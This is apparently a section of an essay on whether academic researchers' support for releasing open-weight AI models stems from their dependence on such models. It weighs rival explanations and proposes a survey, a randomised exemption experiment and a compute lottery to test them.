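Some companies with far more compute than any university also defend open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined the industry letter of July 2026, although both offer mostly closed models. The version that Microsoft published argues that many outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Academics had made similar arguments in their own letters since 2023. A shortage of GPUs cannot explain why Google endorsed these arguments, so academics who make them are not necessarily motivated by a shortage either.

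The comparison is limited because a company's signature reflects its commercial strategy and may not match its researchers' beliefs. Individual employees' opinions would be more useful. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a second letter, published on 28 July, in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. One of them was Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had signed the letter in favour of open weights. Concern about AI's dangers and support for open weights can evidently exist in the same company, so a survey should measure them separately.

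### Other reasons to favour open release

Academics could favour open release for several reasons unrelated to bias. Each leads to different predictions about who will favour release most and what would happen if a restriction exempted academic use.

| Explanation | Who should favour release most | What an academic exemption should change |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from dependence | Researchers who need the weights | They take new evidence of danger more seriously, though older opinions may persist |
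| A wish to protect their own research, without bias | Researchers who need the weights | They support the rule more, but their risk estimates stay the same |
| Scientific norms | Researchers who favour openness in other matters too | Little |
| Knowledge of what models can do | Researchers who understand the models best, if the danger really is small | Little |
| Distrust of corporate power | Researchers who think companies control too much | Little, unless it also reduces the companies' control |
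| Selection into academia | People who already favoured openness as students | Little |

Scientific norms are the best-documented alternative to dependence as an explanation for academics' views, because academics argued for openness long before they depended on companies' models. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal Machine Learning resigned in support of a new journal that put its papers online for free. In the early 2010s, academics still built most of the largest models themselves, so they had little reason to worry about what companies would publish.

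More recently, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed 2,385 reviewers and authors in machine learning. About 33 per cent wanted conferences to publish the reviews of every submitted paper. Another 56 per cent wanted reviews published for accepted papers, with rejected authors free to choose. Academics and their colleagues in industry thus favour openness even in peer review, where it brings them no free models or compute.

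Support was much lower for openness that might harm the researchers themselves. Only about 27 per cent wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts, and many worried about resubmission bias, in which reviewers judge a paper more harshly because they know another conference rejected it. Researchers do hold a norm of openness, but they apply it less readily when it could harm them. Academics receive many of the benefits of open weights, while much of the harm falls on victims of fraud or cyberattacks. Academics' support for open release could therefore be sincere and still be stronger than it would be if they bore more of the risk.

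Knowledge is harder to separate from dependence, since people who fine-tune open models every day both need them and understand them. Comparing researchers with the public, who have neither the stake nor the expertise, does little to separate the two, even if both groups are asked the same question, because either knowledge or bias could explain why researchers were more favourable to open-sourcing than voters. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47 per cent of American voters polled in September 2023 opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23 per cent supported it. AIPI is an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, and its question differed from the one in the London survey.

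Expertise does not simply make people less worried. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Expertise may also be narrower than it looks. A student who has spent a year with an 8-billion-parameter model knows its weaknesses well, but may know little about how a model several hundred times larger performs in a cyberattack. The student could therefore underestimate the larger model's danger without any motivated reasoning.

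Distrust of companies is also common. Most respondents to the London survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, and 47 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of industry researchers said that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Such a rule would make both open-weight and closed models harder to build, so many academics supported a restriction that could leave them with fewer models to use. Perhaps few of them considered this when they answered, but distrust of companies still explains their answer more easily than dependence does.

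An academic who distrusts companies should object most to arrangements that leave a company in charge, such as API-only access. The same person might accept a limit on publication if a public institute held the weights and decided who could study them. The surveys didn't offer that choice, so they can't show how many academics object to restrictions in general and how many object only to corporate control.

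Selection into academia could by itself create a large gap in views between academics and others. Suppose that half of 1,000 doctoral students favour open release and half are wary of it. If 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second stay in academia, academia will have 300 supporters and 200 sceptics, and the numbers will be reversed among those who leave. A later survey would show 60 per cent support in academia and 40 per cent elsewhere, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an effect of depending on open models.

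### A study that would settle more

A better study would first measure dependence directly. Researchers could invite people who recently published AI papers to take part and, with their consent, use software like Dunivin's to identify the models in those papers. They would also ask how many GPUs each person can use and which projects would stop without downloadable weights, because a person may use a model without needing it. The sample should include company researchers and academics who rarely use language models.

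Participants would then take a short test of what current models can do and answer questions about openness in peer review, trust in companies and the opinions they held as students. Researchers could then compare people who differ in dependence but are otherwise similar. Cause and effect would still be uncertain, since memories of old opinions are unreliable and no questionnaire can cover every difference.

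An experiment could remove much of that doubt. Each participant would read about a proposed ban on publishing models above a certain level of hacking ability. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read that the rule let universities keep downloading and fine-tuning the models. Everyone would then read the same safety tests and estimate the chance of a specific harm, such as a major cyberattack within a year that would not happen without publication. They would give their opinion of the rule only after making this estimate.

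The order matters because the psychological experiments suggest that a stake has more effect when people know about it before they see the evidence. An exemption shouldn't change how dangerous the tests show a model to be. If dependent researchers gave higher estimates of the danger when their work was exempt, and other researchers' estimates stayed about the same, motivated reasoning would be the most natural explanation. If only the dependent researchers' support for the rule changed, they would simply be protecting their research.

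The exemption would have to be simple and believable, which real exemptions often aren't. For example, the EU AI Act's exception for free and open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) doubts that it would protect researchers who publish models on GitHub. A participant who knows this might reasonably ignore a promise to exempt academics, so the study should ask whether participants believe the exemption would protect their access.

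The experiment would also need many participants. It has four groups, because researchers who do and don't depend on open weights would each see the rule with or without the exemption. Suppose that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the study is looking for an exemption effect that is 5 points larger among dependent researchers. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

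4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 502 people.

That makes about 2,000 in total. If 4.3 per cent of those invited gave usable answers, as in the London survey, the study would need about 47,000 invitations, roughly half the number that O'Donovan and colleagues sent. Finding a 3-point effect, the size of the worried student's error, would take about 5,600 participants and 130,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues identified only 165,226 authors, so a study could easily miss a small bias, even though that bias might reverse a close decision. Asking participants to estimate the risk for several models, or paying them to take part, would make the study more practical.

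A single experiment could also miss a bias that had built up over years, since one paragraph about an exemption might not change a settled opinion. To test for this, the study could follow researchers before and after their university gained compute. But a modest increase in GPUs might only let a laboratory run larger open-weight models, without reducing its dependence on them.

The comparison would work best with researchers who received enough compute to train their own models. If a public programme had more good proposals than it could support, it could choose among them by lottery, and the study could survey winners and losers before the draw and again a year or two later. The lottery would make the two groups similar in their norms, knowledge and earlier opinions. If the winners came to need companies' weights less and their risk estimates rose compared with the losers', that would be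 good evidence that dependence had held the estimates down. The winners might also have learned about the dangers by training models, so the study would have to repeat its test of knowledge.

Participants should also forecast events that will be settled within a year, such as whether investigators will trace a major cyberattack to an open-weight model. Over enough forecasts, the outcomes would help show whether the dependent researchers had been too relaxed about the risks or the others too worried. They would be an imperfect guide, because investigators can miss a model's role.
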